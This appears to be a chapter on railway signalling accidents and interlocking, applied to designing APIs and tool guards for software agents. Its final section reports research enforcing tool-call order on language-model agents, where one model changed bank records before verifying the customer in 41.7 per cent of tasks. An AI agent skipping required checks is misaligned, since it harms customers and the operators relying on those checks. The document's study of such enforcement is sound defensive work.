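At about 8.10 a.m. on 12 December 1988, a commuter train from Poole came round a curve near Clapham Junction, in London, and hit the back of a train from Basingstoke standing on the same line. It then struck an empty train going the other way. The collision killed 35 people and seriously injured 69. The public inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), found that the last signal the Poole driver passed, WF138, had cleared him to proceed while the Basingstoke train stood beyond it.

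WF138 was a two-week-old automatic signal that turned red when a train occupied the track circuits beyond it, first DL and then DM. The relays for both circuits were in the Clapham Junction signal box, almost a mile away. The old wiring ran from the DM relay straight to a fuse. Because the new signal also depended on DL, a technician ran new wires on 27 November from the DM relay to the DL relay and on to the fuse, which put the two contacts in series.

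He should then have removed the old wire, but he left it attached at the fuse. He disconnected it at the relay end and pushed it aside, without cutting it back or tying it down. On 11 December he returned to change the relay next to DM. The work disturbed the old wire, and its bare end touched the terminal it had come from. Current could now reach the fuse without passing through the DL contact.

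The designers had specified "DL is clear and DM is clear". The old wire gave the current a permanent path beside the DL contact, so the circuit no longer depended on DL:

| Position of the train ahead | WF138 as designed | WF138 with the old wire touching |
|---|---|---|
| past both circuits | proceed | proceed |
| on DL only | red | proceed |
| on DM, or on both | red | red |

The Basingstoke train was in the position shown in the second row. The closed circuit principle did not help, because it protects only against faults that interrupt the current, and this fault supplied current that should not have been there. Railway engineers call a fault that leaves equipment in a dangerous state a wrong-side failure.

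Trains had run past WF138 since early that morning without an accident, because a red signal is not needed when trains are far enough apart. Twenty-nine trains were timetabled to pass in the two hours before the collision, 12 of them in the last half-hour. Four earlier drivers recalled a signal changing unexpectedly in front of them, and each supposed that the signalman had a reason. Hidden accepted a signal engineer's evidence that they could not have been expected to report it. The Basingstoke driver saw WF138 go to red and stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman. He assumed that WF138 was protecting his train from behind, but it could not protect a train on that stretch.

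### What the test missed

A functional test operates the equipment and checks that it responds correctly. Until 11 December the loose end of the old wire touched nothing, so WF138 would have passed such a test, however careful.

A wire count, in which the tester compares the number of wires on each terminal with the diagram, would have found the mistake. The fuse terminal had two wires where the new circuit needed one. As with the spare locks in Taylor's lever frames, the tester has to inspect the parts because the equipment behaves correctly with or without the fault.

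British Rail had required a wire count since April 1987. The engineer in charge of testing had the time and staff to make one on 27 November but did not. Several testers did not believe the instruction was in force, and another engineer had drafted a test certificate that implied they were following it. The technician had never received a separate 1983 instruction to insulate and secure loose wires. He had also had one day off in the previous 13 weeks. *Modern Railways* columnist Ford (2018) calls him overtired in *A temporary wire left in place was the cause of the August accident*, but Hidden rejected physical tiredness as an explanation and blamed a loss of concentration from working week after week without a break.

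Hidden recommended changes to the way British Rail altered signalling:

- Staff should cut back, insulate and secure redundant wires before new equipment goes into use.
- Somebody who did not do the wiring should count the wires, and the person in charge of testing should document the count.
- Every commissioning should have a testing plan and one person in overall charge of testing, who does not report to the managers of the installation work.
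- British Rail should train and certify its testers and monitor overtime.
- British Rail should investigate every wrong-side failure that had the potential for danger and no other protection, and report it to the Railway Inspectorate.

According to Hidden, the lessons of incidents at Oxted in 1985 and Queenstown Road in June 1988 should have prevented the Clapham Junction accident, but British Rail had not investigated those incidents thoroughly or passed the lessons on to staff.

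### Bad Aibling, 2016

On 9 February 2016 two passenger trains collided head-on on the single-track line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, in Bavaria. The interlocking had correct information and refused a dangerous movement, but the dispatcher, the German counterpart of a signalman, overrode it. *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), by Germany's federal accident investigators (BEU), lists 11 dead and 90 injured. One of the injured died two months later.

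The trains should have passed each other at Kolbermoor. The dispatcher controlled both stations from a panel connected to a relay interlocking of the geographical type, installed in 1977. The accident happened in four steps:

1. He authorised the train from Kolbermoor to proceed towards Bad Aibling. The interlocking locked the single line for that direction.
2. He tried to clear the exit signal at Bad Aibling for the other train. The signal stayed at stop, as it should have done.
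3. He took this for a fault in the equipment and switched on the substitute signal, an extra light that authorises a driver to pass a signal at stop. He did the same at the next signal along the line.
4. The trains collided just after 6.47 a.m.

After the accident, BEU tested the lock that protects against opposing trains and found that it worked in both directions. The interlocking allowed the substitute signal at the exit only if the points were locked, and the one at the second signal only if a train occupied the section before it. Neither condition depended on whether a train was coming the other way.

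A criminal court focused on the dispatcher's distraction, as he had been playing an online game on his phone. The signalling specialist Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, accepts that he was distracted but thinks this cannot be the whole explanation, because several other factors made the mistake easier to make and harder to correct.

The panel did not show why the signal would not clear. Panels for such lines usually have indicators that show the direction in which trains may run, but this one had none. It also showed a section between signals as only partly occupied when the whole section was in use. A 1984 directive had required the railway to add the direction control to older installations as funds allowed, but it set no deadline. Pachl thinks the indicators would have made the dispatcher much more likely to see why the signal would not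 clear.

The rules had a similar gap because they covered what a dispatcher should do once he had identified a fault, but not how to establish that a fault existed. Before using the substitute signal, he had to check that the last train to use each section had left it. BEU pointed out that the relevant train may be one that has permission but has not yet run, and Pachl notes that the rule's past tense does not fit this case. An interlocking records the routes it has locked because a track can be empty and still reserved for a train.

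When the dispatcher realised his mistake, he made an emergency call. His radio terminal offered two kinds, and he chose the one labelled for the line, which reached track workers but not the trains. BEU recommended combining both calls in one button.

The accident bears out Lascelles's fear that signalmen would mistake a correct refusal for a failure. Pachl says the decisive mistakes in two 2017 incidents, a collision near Meerbusch and a near miss at Gruiten, also came when staff had to work out why equipment had not responded.

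### Why there is a way round, and how railways guard it

In a fail-safe design, a failed track circuit holds its signal at stop until someone repairs the circuit, so staff need a manual way to move trains past the signal. The more reliably a railway turns faults into stop signals, the more often staff have to move trains past signals that are at stop only because of a fault. German railway law, which BEU quotes, forbids a train from entering a single line that an opposing train is using, but allows exceptions when equipment has failed.

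Without an official way round, staff are likely to find their own, like the nineteenth-century signalmen who removed the locks on race days. An official one lets the railway set conditions and keep a record. Railways use several kinds of guard, and each leaves something open:

| Guard | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | two minutes before a cancelled route releases | a train that needs longer to reach the signal and stop |
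| Special command with an automatic record | a counter on the substitute signal | the record does not prevent the movement |
| Technical condition | points locked before the substitute signal can light | any danger the condition does not cover, such as an opposing train |
| Rule for diagnosis | the dispatcher must first assume that the refusal is correct | a mistaken diagnosis |
| Movement at low speed | the first train after an override must be able to stop short of anything its driver sees | another train approaching at full speed |

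A counter can show whether staff are using the override routinely. At Bad Aibling it recorded 12 uses of the substitute signal in about three months, including two for the train in the collision. Two others were on the same line, where a train had broken down. BEU found a plausible reason for each of the remaining uses and concluded that staff had generally used the signal as intended. The accident therefore does not fit the usual explanation that constant use of the override had made people careless.

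Pachl writes that railway specialists abroad were surprised that such a cautious railway let its dispatchers bypass all the technical protection with a single recorded action. Elsewhere, a driver passing a failed signal must normally proceed on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction. The German substitute signal did not require this.

In 2018 the German infrastructure company DB Netz adopted two Swiss rules. Under the first, if a signal will not clear, the dispatcher must assume that somebody has omitted an operation or that there is an operational reason, such as another train, and may treat it as a fault only after ruling these out. The second requires the first train authorised to proceed despite the fault to run on sight.

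Running on sight protects well against a train standing on the line, but less well against an opposing train with a clear signal, which on this line could have been travelling at up to 120 km/h and needed about 1,000 metres to stop. If the overridden train runs at 32 km/h, roughly the American limit for restricted speed, instead of 120 km/h, and neither driver brakes, the closing speed falls from 240 to 152 km/h. The energy of the collision depends on the square of that speed, so it falls by about 60 per cent. The slower train also gives the dispatcher more time to discover the mistake. But both trains have to run on sight for both drivers to be able to stop in time, and a dispatcher who has forgotten the other train will not tell its driver to slow down.

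The diagnosis rule might have prevented the collision, but it depends on the dispatcher following it. BEU also recommended that the railway review the conditions under which the substitute signal can light, and add technical or operating conditions to reduce the risk. An interlocking could, for example, refuse the substitute signal while it has a route locked for an opposing train. But the opposing route may be locked because of a fault, and staff would then need a way to bypass this restriction too.

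Pressure for punctuality works against all these guards. Pachl reports complaints that fallback procedures slow traffic too much when something fails. He answers that if procedures meant for rare exceptions noticeably affect punctuality, the railway has too many failures and should not relax the procedures.

### Waterloo, 2017

On 15 August 2017, twenty-nine years after Clapham Junction, wiring left over from an alteration again endangered a train on the lines into Waterloo. A passenger train left platform 11 under a green signal, reached a set of points that lay between their two positions, and hit the side of an engineering train on the adjoining line. Nobody died, and Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* calls the collision a gentle sideswipe.

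Points detection is meant to keep a signal at stop when the points are not in position. According to *Collision at London Waterloo*, a presentation of the official investigation, staff had added wiring to the detection circuits during testing that made the points appear to be in position when they were not. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch calls this wiring "uncontrolled" because it was not part of the approved design. It was still in place when trains began to run.

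At Clapham Junction the technician forgot to remove a wire, whereas at Waterloo somebody deliberately added one to solve a problem with a test. In both cases the extra wire bypassed a contact that should have kept the signal at stop. A wire count can find an added wire only if the tester makes it after the last change. The safe order is to finish the alteration, count the wires, test the equipment and then let trains run. Interlocking makes it impossible for a signalman to clear a signal too early, but it doesn't stop engineers from skipping one of these steps, so they have to follow a procedure.

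RAIB's *Report 19/2018* noted the similarities with Clapham Junction and expressed concern that the lessons of Hidden's inquiry "may be fading from the railway industry’s collective memory". Its first recommendation was that Network Rail improve the knowledge and attitudes of the people who design, install and test signalling. Two more were that the contractors OSL Rail and Mott MacDonald develop their staff's non-technical skills.

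According to *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2022), the regulator listed all three recommendations as implemented by March 2022. The *Recommendation Status Report* records that Network Rail told the regulator it had completed its actions, but completing a training programme does not show that the next tester will remove a temporary wire.

### Balasore, 2023

The same kind of error caused a far worse accident in India. On 2 June 2023 the Coromandel Express, travelling at more than 120 km/h, approached Bahanaga Bazar station in the Balasore district of Odisha under a green signal for the main line. The points led to a loop line instead, where a goods train was standing. The express ran into it, and some of its derailed coaches obstructed the adjoining track, where another passenger train struck them. More than 290 people died.

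That July, India's railway minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave Parliament the findings of the official safety inquiry. The inquiry attributed the collision to mistakes in altering the signalling circuits, some made in the past and others while replacing the barrier at a nearby level crossing. As a result, the signal showed green for the main line while the points were set for the loop.

The station had an electronic interlocking. If its rules required the points to be set for the main line before the signal cleared, a proof of those rules would have succeeded both before and after the faulty alteration, because the proofs described in the previous section assume that the inputs are correct. At Balasore, the wiring supplied a false input.

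The consequences at Waterloo were slight because the train was just leaving a platform. The similarity of the causes suggests that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how serious a signalling fault is. Modern Railways worried that the industry had not grasped how serious Waterloo was because nobody had died. Hidden's recommendation that British Rail classify wrong-side failures by their potential for danger, whatever the outcome, avoids that mistake.

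### How much four accidents can show

These accidents show only failures, because inquiries are held after collisions, not when an interlocking refuses a conflicting route and the signalman waits. The counter at Bad Aibling recorded how often staff used the substitute signal, but not how often the interlocking refused a route. Without a count of refusals, nobody can calculate what proportion of dangerous commands an interlocking stops or how many people it has saved.

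The choice of accidents also affects which causes seem common. Three of the four followed alterations, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all signalling failures do. These four are well known because they killed many people or repeated an earlier mistake. Other accidents, such as the collision at Cowan, happened although nobody had altered the equipment.

Accident totals are only weak evidence of how interlocking affects safety. Pachl reports that significant accidents on German railways had almost halved since the railway reform of 1994, although investigators recorded over 10 per cent more dangerous events in 2017 than in 2016. These totals include accidents that no interlocking could prevent, and brakes, level crossings and train protection also changed over the period. Germany had used interlocking long before 1994, so the decline does not measure its effect.

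The Board of Trade's figures for 1870 to 1872 came closer to measuring this, because the inspectors attributed individual accidents to the lack of interlocking. But the inspectors counted only accidents where interlocking was missing, not those it prevented elsewhere.

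## Applying interlocking rules to an API

An API can refuse commands as a lever frame does if its designer first writes the equivalent of a locking sheet. Some APIs already do this for single operations. Amazon's storage service, S3, refuses to delete a bucket (a named container for files) while files remain in it. Most web APIs use HTTP, in which every reply carries a three-digit code, and S3 answers this request with the code 409. *409 Conflict* explains that the code is for a valid request that the server cannot carry out in its current state. The rule prevents accidental deletion, but an agent that is refused can still empty the bucket and ask again.

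In this section's example, a software agent has to migrate a company's database of orders, which means changing the structure of its tables and rewriting the existing records to fit. A failed migration can damage every record, so before migrating, the agent should stop other programs from writing to the database and then take a backup.

### Three flags and four states

Three flags describe the database, and each is on or off:

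- **W**: writes are open, so programs may change records.
- **B**: a fresh backup exists, meaning one taken since writes last stopped.
- **M**: a migration is running.

Three rules relate them:

1. M excludes W, because a program writing during the migration could store a record in the old structure.
2. M requires B, because nobody could undo a failed migration without a backup.
3. W excludes B, because a backup taken before new writes is stale, and restoring it would lose those writes.

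Three flags have eight combinations. Each rule forbids two, but the rules overlap, so together they forbid four and allow four. The table shows what happens in each allowed state when an agent asks to change one flag:

| Present state | Change W | Change B | Change M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes open | writes stop | refused | refused |
| All three flags off | writes open | API takes a backup | refused |
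| Backup only | refused | B goes off | migration starts |
| Backup, migration running | refused | refused | migration ends |

The API refuses six of the 12 possible requests. The other six are moves up or down one row, so the four states form a line. To get from open writes to a running migration, an agent has to change all three flags. Of the six possible orders, the API accepts only stopping writes, backing up and then migrating. As with the lever frames, this order follows from the rules, so nobody had to specify it separately.

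To go back, the agent has to turn B off before it can reopen writes. Turning B off doesn't have to delete the backup file, but no migration can rely on that file afterward.

Rule 1 is a spare lock, like those on the five-lever locking sheet, because rules 2 and 3 already keep W and M apart. It is still worth having because, if another developer later relaxed rule 3 to count last night's backup as fresh, rule 1 would keep writes closed during a migration.

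### The migration that runs twice

Only B is on just before the migration begins and when it ends, so the API will accept the same migration again. A migration that converts prices from pounds to pence would then multiply them by 100 a second time.

The flags have the same values in both states, just as the levers and track circuits did for *free* and *timing* in the approach-locking table. The API needs a record of completed work. Suppose it keeps a fourth flag for this migration, D for done, which goes on when the migration succeeds and prevents M from going on again. There are now seven allowed states, four with D off and three with D on. The API refuses 11 of the 21 possible requests to change W, B or M. The seven states still form a line, but the step from "migration running" to "done" is one-way.

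The best place to record whether a migration has run is the database it changes. If someone restores a backup made before the migration, the record returns to "not done" along with the data. A record kept elsewhere would still show the migration as done, and the API would refuse to run it on the restored data, which needs it.

The most likely cause of a second migration is a lost reply. The agent asks for the migration, the connection drops, and the agent cannot know whether the server received the request. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a remedy that payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The client generates a unique value, the idempotency key, and sends it with the request and with every retry. Jena and Dalal recommend these answers:

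| What arrives | What the server does |
|---|---|
| A new key | processes the request |
| A known key, first request finished | returns the first result again, whether success or error |
| A known key, first request still running | refuses with 409 Conflict |
| A known key with different content | refuses with 422 Unprocessable Content |
| No key, where the API requires one | refuses with 400 Bad Request |

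The proposal is a draft, and the October 2025 version was due to expire in April 2026. It depends on the client sending the same key with each retry. An agent that restarts and loses its notes will generate a new key, and so will a second agent with the same task. The server may also delete old keys, after which a late retry looks like a new request. The API needs the key, which identifies a request, to give a retry the right answer. It also needs flag D, which identifies the work, to stop the same work from running again under another key.

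### A second agent

A lever frame usually had one signalman, or several in the same room. An API may have many clients that know nothing of one another. Suppose agent 1 has to migrate the database while agent 2 has to load a file of new orders, for which it needs writes open:

| Step | Request | Answer | Flags on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 stops writes | accepted | none |
| 2 | agent 1 takes a backup | accepted | B |
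| 3 | agent 2 turns B off | accepted | none |
| 4 | agent 2 opens writes | accepted | W |
| 5 | agent 1 starts the migration | refused | W |

The rules held throughout and the data are safe, but agent 1 has wasted a backup and must start again. If agent 2 keeps reopening writes, the migration may never run. A route panel avoids this by letting the operator reserve a whole route in one request, and the API can likewise offer one operation called "migrate". That operation needs more of the railway's rules than the three flags do:

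| Rule | On the railway | In the migration API |
|---|---|---|
| Take every lock before the first effect | solid-state interlocking (SSI) locks all the sub-routes before any points move | reserve the database before stopping writes |
| Grant or refuse the whole operation | one failed test discards the route request | a refused migration leaves every flag as it was |
| Check the actual state | points detection | ask the database whether any write is still in progress |
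| After a cancellation, hold everything until effects in flight have ended | approach locking | keep the database reserved until the last statement has stopped |
| Release in order | sectional release | free a table only after the migration has passed it |
| Restart in the restrictive state | SSI's start-up modes | refuse changes until the API has read the database's state again |
| Keep overrides separate and recorded | the counter on the substitute signal | a different operation with different credentials |

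### Reserving the whole operation

When agent 1 asks to migrate, the API tests every condition and reserves the database in one indivisible step. Writes stop only after that. If agent 2 has already reserved the database for its load, the API refuses agent 1's request with a 409 and changes nothing. If the API tested and reserved in two separate steps, both agents could find the database free, as in the SSI example with section 7.

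Reserving everything at once also prevents deadlock. Suppose the migration also covers a customers database, and agent 2 needs both databases too. If agent 1 reserves orders and then asks for customers while agent 2 does the reverse, each holds what the other needs and neither can continue. If each has to ask for both databases in one request, the agent whose request the API handles first gets both. The other gets neither, so it holds no reservation that could block the first.

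This reduces capacity somewhat, since the customer database stays reserved while the agent is still working on orders. An agent also may not know at the start everything it will need. If it discovers halfway through that it needs a third database, the safe course is to release everything and make a larger request, which may mean restoring the backup first. The API could instead let the agent add the database to its reservation, provided the API refuses at once if the database is busy, so that the agent never waits while holding the others. If the API refuses, the agent still has to decide what to do with the unfinished migration.

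### Acting on an old reading

Agent 1 reads that the database is at schema version 7 and spends ten minutes writing a migration for it. Meanwhile, agent 2 migrates the database to version 8 and resets all the flags to their earlier values. The record of completed work does not block agent 1's migration, because it is a different migration, and none of the three rules blocks it either. But it would now run on tables with a schema it was not written for.

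HTTP lets a server refuse a change based on an out-of-date read. When a client reads a resource (anything with an address in the API), the server can attach a label called an ETag, which changes whenever the resource does. The client sends the ETag back with its change in an If-Match header. If the ETag is no longer current, the server must not make the change, and usually replies with 412 Precondition Failed. In the example, agent 1 gets a 412, reads the database's state again and sees structure 8.

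The label protects only the resource it came from. *Agentic State Transfer* (2026), an IETF draft on objects that people and automated clients edit at the same time, warns against using an ETag from one resource as a condition on another. If the flags, the structure number and the migration record were three resources, each with its own label, agent 1 could send a current label for the flags and still be wrong about the structure. They should therefore be one resource with one label. The draft also requires the server to compare the label and commit the change in one atomic step.

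The API needs both If-Match and the three rules. An agent that has just read the state has a current label, so its request to open writes in the middle of a migration would pass the If-Match check, and only the rule that M excludes W would stop it. The three rules allowed agent 1's outdated migration, and only the If-Match check stopped it.

HTTP also lets a server answer a failed If-Match with success if the change appears to have happened already. This does no harm if two agents both ask for structure 8, because one migration satisfies both. But it can mislead clients if a request depends on the old value. Suppose two agents each read that three copies of a program are running, and each sets the number to four to add one. The second request fails its condition, but the number is already four, so the server could report success to both agents although it has added only one copy. If clients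 don't coordinate, the server should return 412 whenever the condition fails.

Clients can normally choose whether to send If-Match, so If-Match alone is closer to a rule in a signalman's handbook than to a lock. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines 428 Precondition Required, which a server can return to refuse a request that lacks a condition. The API standard of GIG Cymru, the Welsh health service, makes this refusal compulsory for resources that require If-Match.

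An agent cannot rely on other servers doing the same to prevent conflicts, because 428 is optional, as Nottingham and Fielding point out. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Strauss (2025) quotes a message comparing such conditions to an imaginary header called "If-YouFeelLikeIt", which most servers would not support, and asks whether servers may therefore safely ignore If-Match. If a server does ignore it, the server makes the agent's change without checking the condition, and the agent may take the success as proof that nothing had changed.

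### Commanded and actual

Flag W turns off when an agent asks to stop writes, but a long write that began earlier may still be running. If the backup starts at once, it may miss that write. The API should refuse new writes as soon as it receives the request, and allow a backup only when the database reports that the last write has finished. This is the same principle as first and last motion in a lever frame.

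A backup program can report success after writing a file that nobody can restore, so the API should turn on flag B only after restoring the file to a spare database and comparing the result with the original. It should turn off flag M when the database has no migration statement still running. If the database does not respond, the API cannot determine whether writes are open, so it should refuse both backups, which need writes closed, and new writes, which need them open.

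An HTTP server returns 202 Accepted when it has accepted a request but not finished processing it, and the work may still fail or never start. Under HTTP, the server cannot send a second status code when the work ends, so the reply should tell the client where to check progress. An agent that treats 202 as completion makes the mistake that indication locking prevented on power frames.

A flag can also be wrong because a program bypassed the API. An administrator's script that logs in to the database directly can write while W is off. Barnes's distinction between locking the levers and locking the points applies here. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Chubby, a Google service from which programs obtain advisory locks. An advisory lock excludes only programs that ask for it, so a program that forgets to ask can still change the data.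 To make a write during migration impossible, the API has to revoke write permission in the database itself from every account except the migration's.

### When a lease runs out

If Agent 1 crashes while holding a lock with no time limit, the database stays locked forever. Designers therefore use a lease, a lock that expires unless the holder renews it. The two-minute timer in approach locking solved the same problem for a train standing at a signal.

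Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, shows why a lease alone is unsafe. In his example, a program takes a lock, reads a file, changes the contents, writes the file back and releases the lock. He calls this sequence broken "even if you have a perfect lock service". The program may pause after reading the file, for example while the runtime clears unused memory. If the pause outlasts the lease, the program can resume and write the file even though it no longer holds the lock.

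Here is the same failure in the migration, with a 60-second lease:

| Time | What happens | Latest lease number the database has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | agent 1 gets lease 1 and gives its number to the database | 1 |
| 20 s | agent 1 reads a batch of records, then pauses | 1 |
| 60 s | lease 1 expires | 1 |
| 65 s | agent 2 gets lease 2 and gives its number to the database | 2 |
| 70 s | agent 2 changes the same records | 2 |
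| 90 s | agent 1 resumes and sends its batch | 2 |

Without the last column, the database accepts agent 1's batch at 90 seconds and overwrites agent 2's changes. Agent 1 could check the time before writing, but it might pause between the check and the write, or the network might delay the message. A longer lease makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A railway can base its timer on braking distances because a moving train has to stop or arrive within some period, but a program can stay paused for any length of time. According to the documentation of etcd, a data store that programs use to coordinate, expiry also depends on the clocks of both the lock service and the client, so a clock error can end a lease early.

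The remedy is a fencing token, which is the lease number in the table. The lock service issues a higher number with each lease, the client sends that number with every write, and the database rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. At 90 seconds agent 1 sends a write with number 1, but the database has already received 2, so the write fails. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between computers, documents the same sequence, in which the service rejects the paused client's late request. The database has to do the checking because agent 1 cannot detect that it is late.

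Agent 2 has to present its number before it reads anything. If it read the records first and presented its number only with its first write, agent 1's late batch could arrive in between. The database would accept the batch, and agent 2 would then overwrite it with changes based on the older records.

The lock is still needed even if the database can compare tokens. Each new token shuts out the previous holder, so without a lock two agents could keep interrupting each other's migrations and neither would finish. The lock prevents this in normal operation, and the token protects the data if the lock fails.

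Fencing tokens don't protect services that do not check them, such as one that sends emails to customers. For these, the API can only wait after a lease expires. Chubby, for example, has an option that keeps anyone from taking a lock again until a set delay has passed. The signalman's timer imposes a similar wait, but its length is based on how long a train takes to stop, and the lock delay has no such physical basis.

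The second is half-finished work. When agent 1 crashes, its lease expires, but the tables may be partly in structure 7 and partly in structure 8. Expiry means only that agent 1 has stopped renewing the lease, so M should stay on. The next holder should be able only to resume the migration or restore the backup.

### Cancelling and releasing

If agent 1 cancels the migration, the database may be in the middle of a statement that takes minutes to stop, and the tables already converted need restoring. The API should return 202 and keep M on until the database reports that the statement has ended and the tables are restored. A timer would be too short for a large table and needlessly long for a small one.

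A request to cancel a migration should include its run number, not just the database name. Otherwise a delayed request to cancel the migration of "orders" could stop the next agent's run, like the late cancellation that Morley found between two interlockings. If the request names run 41 and run 42 is in progress, the API can discard the request.

Releasing a resource too early is as dangerous as taking it too late. Suppose the migration converts the customers, orders and invoices tables in that order, and the API frees each one as soon as it is finished so that other programs can use it. The rule for freeing orders has to require that the API has freed customers and that the record shows orders converted. If it required only that no migration statement was working on orders, the API would free the table before the migration reached it. The faulty SSI rule for section 6 had the same flaw.

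The API should also record the migration as done before it reopens writes. If it reopened writes first and crashed before recording completion, flag D would be off when it restarted, and the next agent to ask could run the migration again. With completion recorded first, a crash between the two steps leaves writes closed, which delays other programs but does no damage.

### Restarting

After a crash, the API should at first refuse every change, returning 503 Service Unavailable with a `Retry-After` header. Meanwhile, it should read the available state from the database, such as running statements, the schema version and the record of completed migrations.

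The restrictive state is less obvious for writes than for a signal. Closing writes on restart would stop a live shop from taking orders, and opening them could ruin a migration in progress. Points have the same problem, so the API should treat writes as SSI treats points, leaving them as the database reports them and refusing requests to change anything.

The API has to store some facts on disk because the database cannot report them. If a manager bars migrations until an audit ends, the API must save the bar before confirming it, or a restart will silently lift it. The lease numbers also have to survive a restart. If they started again from 1, a database that had recorded 34 would reject the next 33 holders. If the database had also lost its number, it could accept a write from a holder that should have been shut out before the crash.

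### What a refusal should contain

A refusal that gives no reason can pass for a fault, as it did at Bad Aibling. HTTP recommends that a 409 reply contain enough information for the user to recognise the source of the conflict, and Nottingham and Fielding recommend that a 428 explain how to resubmit the request. Suppose agent 2 asks to open writes during run 41. "409 Conflict" alone would leave it to guess. A more useful reply would be:

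```
409 Conflict
{
  "title": "Writes on database 'orders' remain closed",
  "blocked_by": "migration run 41, started 14:02 by agent 1",
  "rule": "writes stay closed while a migration runs",
  "system_fault": false,
  "changes_made": "none",
  "clears_when": "run 41 finishes, or its backup is restored",
  "next_step": "check the status of run 41, then ask again"
}
```

The "blocked_by" line gives the current condition blocking the request, and the "rule" line gives the reason it matters. The line on faults shows whether the refusal comes from a fault, which the Bad Aibling dispatcher misjudged. The response includes "changes_made" because an agent that suspects a partial change may try to repair it. The run number lets agent 2 follow this migration's progress without repeating its request every few seconds.

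The code itself should separate cases that call for different responses:

| Code | What has happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 202 Accepted | the work has started or is waiting to start | check progress before relying on it |
| 409 Conflict | a rule blocks the request in the present state | wait, or remove the blocking condition properly |
| 412 Precondition Failed | the state has changed since the agent read it | read again and reconsider the plan |
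| 428 Precondition Required | the request carried no condition | read the state and resend with If-Match |
| 403 Forbidden | the agent lacks permission | stop and ask a person |
| 503 Service Unavailable | the API is restarting or overloaded | try again after the stated time |

After a 412, the agent should look at what changed before resending the request with the new label. Resending without looking would satisfy the condition but defeat its purpose. The server cannot verify that the agent has looked. It can only include the current state in the refusal, so that the agent can see it without another request.

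### Keeping the override apart

The backup service will fail one day when a migration is urgent, so the API needs a way to override rule 2. Many programs provide one as an option on the ordinary command, often called "force". Any agent that has just been refused can then override the rule by adding one word to the same request.

The railway's experience supports a separate operation for bypassing a condition, which returns 403 when called with the agent's credentials. A person with other credentials would authorise it for one run and name the condition to bypass. The other conditions should stay in force. If someone authorises a migration without a fresh backup, for example, M should still exclude W. The spare lock is necessary in this case because nothing else keeps writes closed while rule 2 is suspended. The substitute signal at Bad Aibling shows the danger of leaving such a condition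 out.

The API should record who authorised each override, for which run, and the state of the flags at the time. It can also easily record every refusal, which the railways in the accident reports did not do. If the log shows that an agent received the same 409 forty times before someone authorised an override, the designer can find out whether the rule was wrong or the message was unclear.

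## Software agents and enforced order: systems, tests and limits

API designers can write rules like those in the previous section, but the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to agents, has no annotation that expresses them. The project's official blog lists four true-or-false annotations that a developer can attach to a tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They state whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with the world outside. If the developer sets none of them, the defaults are cautious and describe a tool that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside. However, "Every property is a hint", and none of the four makes one tool wait for another, so a developer can use them to mark a migration as destructive but not to state that it needs a backup first.

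Researchers have therefore put the check between the agent and its tools. Most of their tests use τ-bench or a successor, in which an agent serves customers of a simulated shop, airline, telephone company or bank. Another language model plays the customer, and a program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

### Checking the phase or checking the call

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) required an agent to verify a bank customer's identity before changing any record, and enforced this rule in two different places.

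The first version was a state machine that divided each conversation into phases, such as verification and execution, and offered the agent only some of its tools in each phase. If the agent reached the execution phase with an unverified customer, the program sent it back. The second version removed the phases and let the agent keep all its tools. If the agent attempted a write before a successful verification, the program intercepted it and asked the agent to verify the customer first.

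| Agent | Tasks with a write before verification | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 4 of 93 | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine with phases | 4 of 90 | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check on every write | 0 of 96 | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The state machine failed because its code had to infer the current phase from the conversation, and a wrong inference let a write through. A lever frame has the same weakness if it relies on a lever's position after the rod connecting it to the points has broken. By contrast, the check on every write depended only on whether verification had succeeded.

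A difference between four tasks and none could be chance, but the zero follows from the design, because the check blocks every early write. The more useful result is that the check did not reduce the number of completed tasks, though it more than doubled the cost, partly because verifying first lengthens some conversations. These figures are for one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which rarely broke the rule even without the check. Without enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote before verifying in 41.7 per cent of tasks. Written instructions cut that to 15.6 per cent, which is still about one task in six.

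### Rules about what has already happened

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Kamath, Zhang and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system in which developers write rules using "before" and "after". One rule for the shop covers looking up an order. The agent must already have called the tool that finds a customer by email, that call must have succeeded, and the customer it found must own the order. Agent-C applies the rules as follows:

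1. The language model generates a tool call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to its record of earlier calls and reads any other facts that the rules need from the tools.
3. A solver works out whether the extended record could still satisfy every rule.
4. If it could not, the model has to generate a different call, up to a set number of attempts.

The third step treats the two kinds of rule differently. If a call depends on an earlier one that is missing, Agent-C refuses it immediately, because making the earlier call afterwards wouldn't satisfy the rule. When a rule requires a later call, the agent may still make it, so Agent-C can only stop the agent from finishing normally without it. If the agent crashes before making that call, it never happens. An interlock can therefore enforce "take a backup before migrating" but can't guarantee "reopen writes afterwards".

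In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving properties of them. LeanGuard admits a call only if a rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check ran without an error. Missing data therefore leads to a refusal, as under the railway's closed loop principle. LeanGuard also records each admitted call before running it, so an agent cannot repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules.

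The tests used five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on shop, airline and telephone tasks. In the table, LeanGuard's refusals name the failed rule and include a hint.

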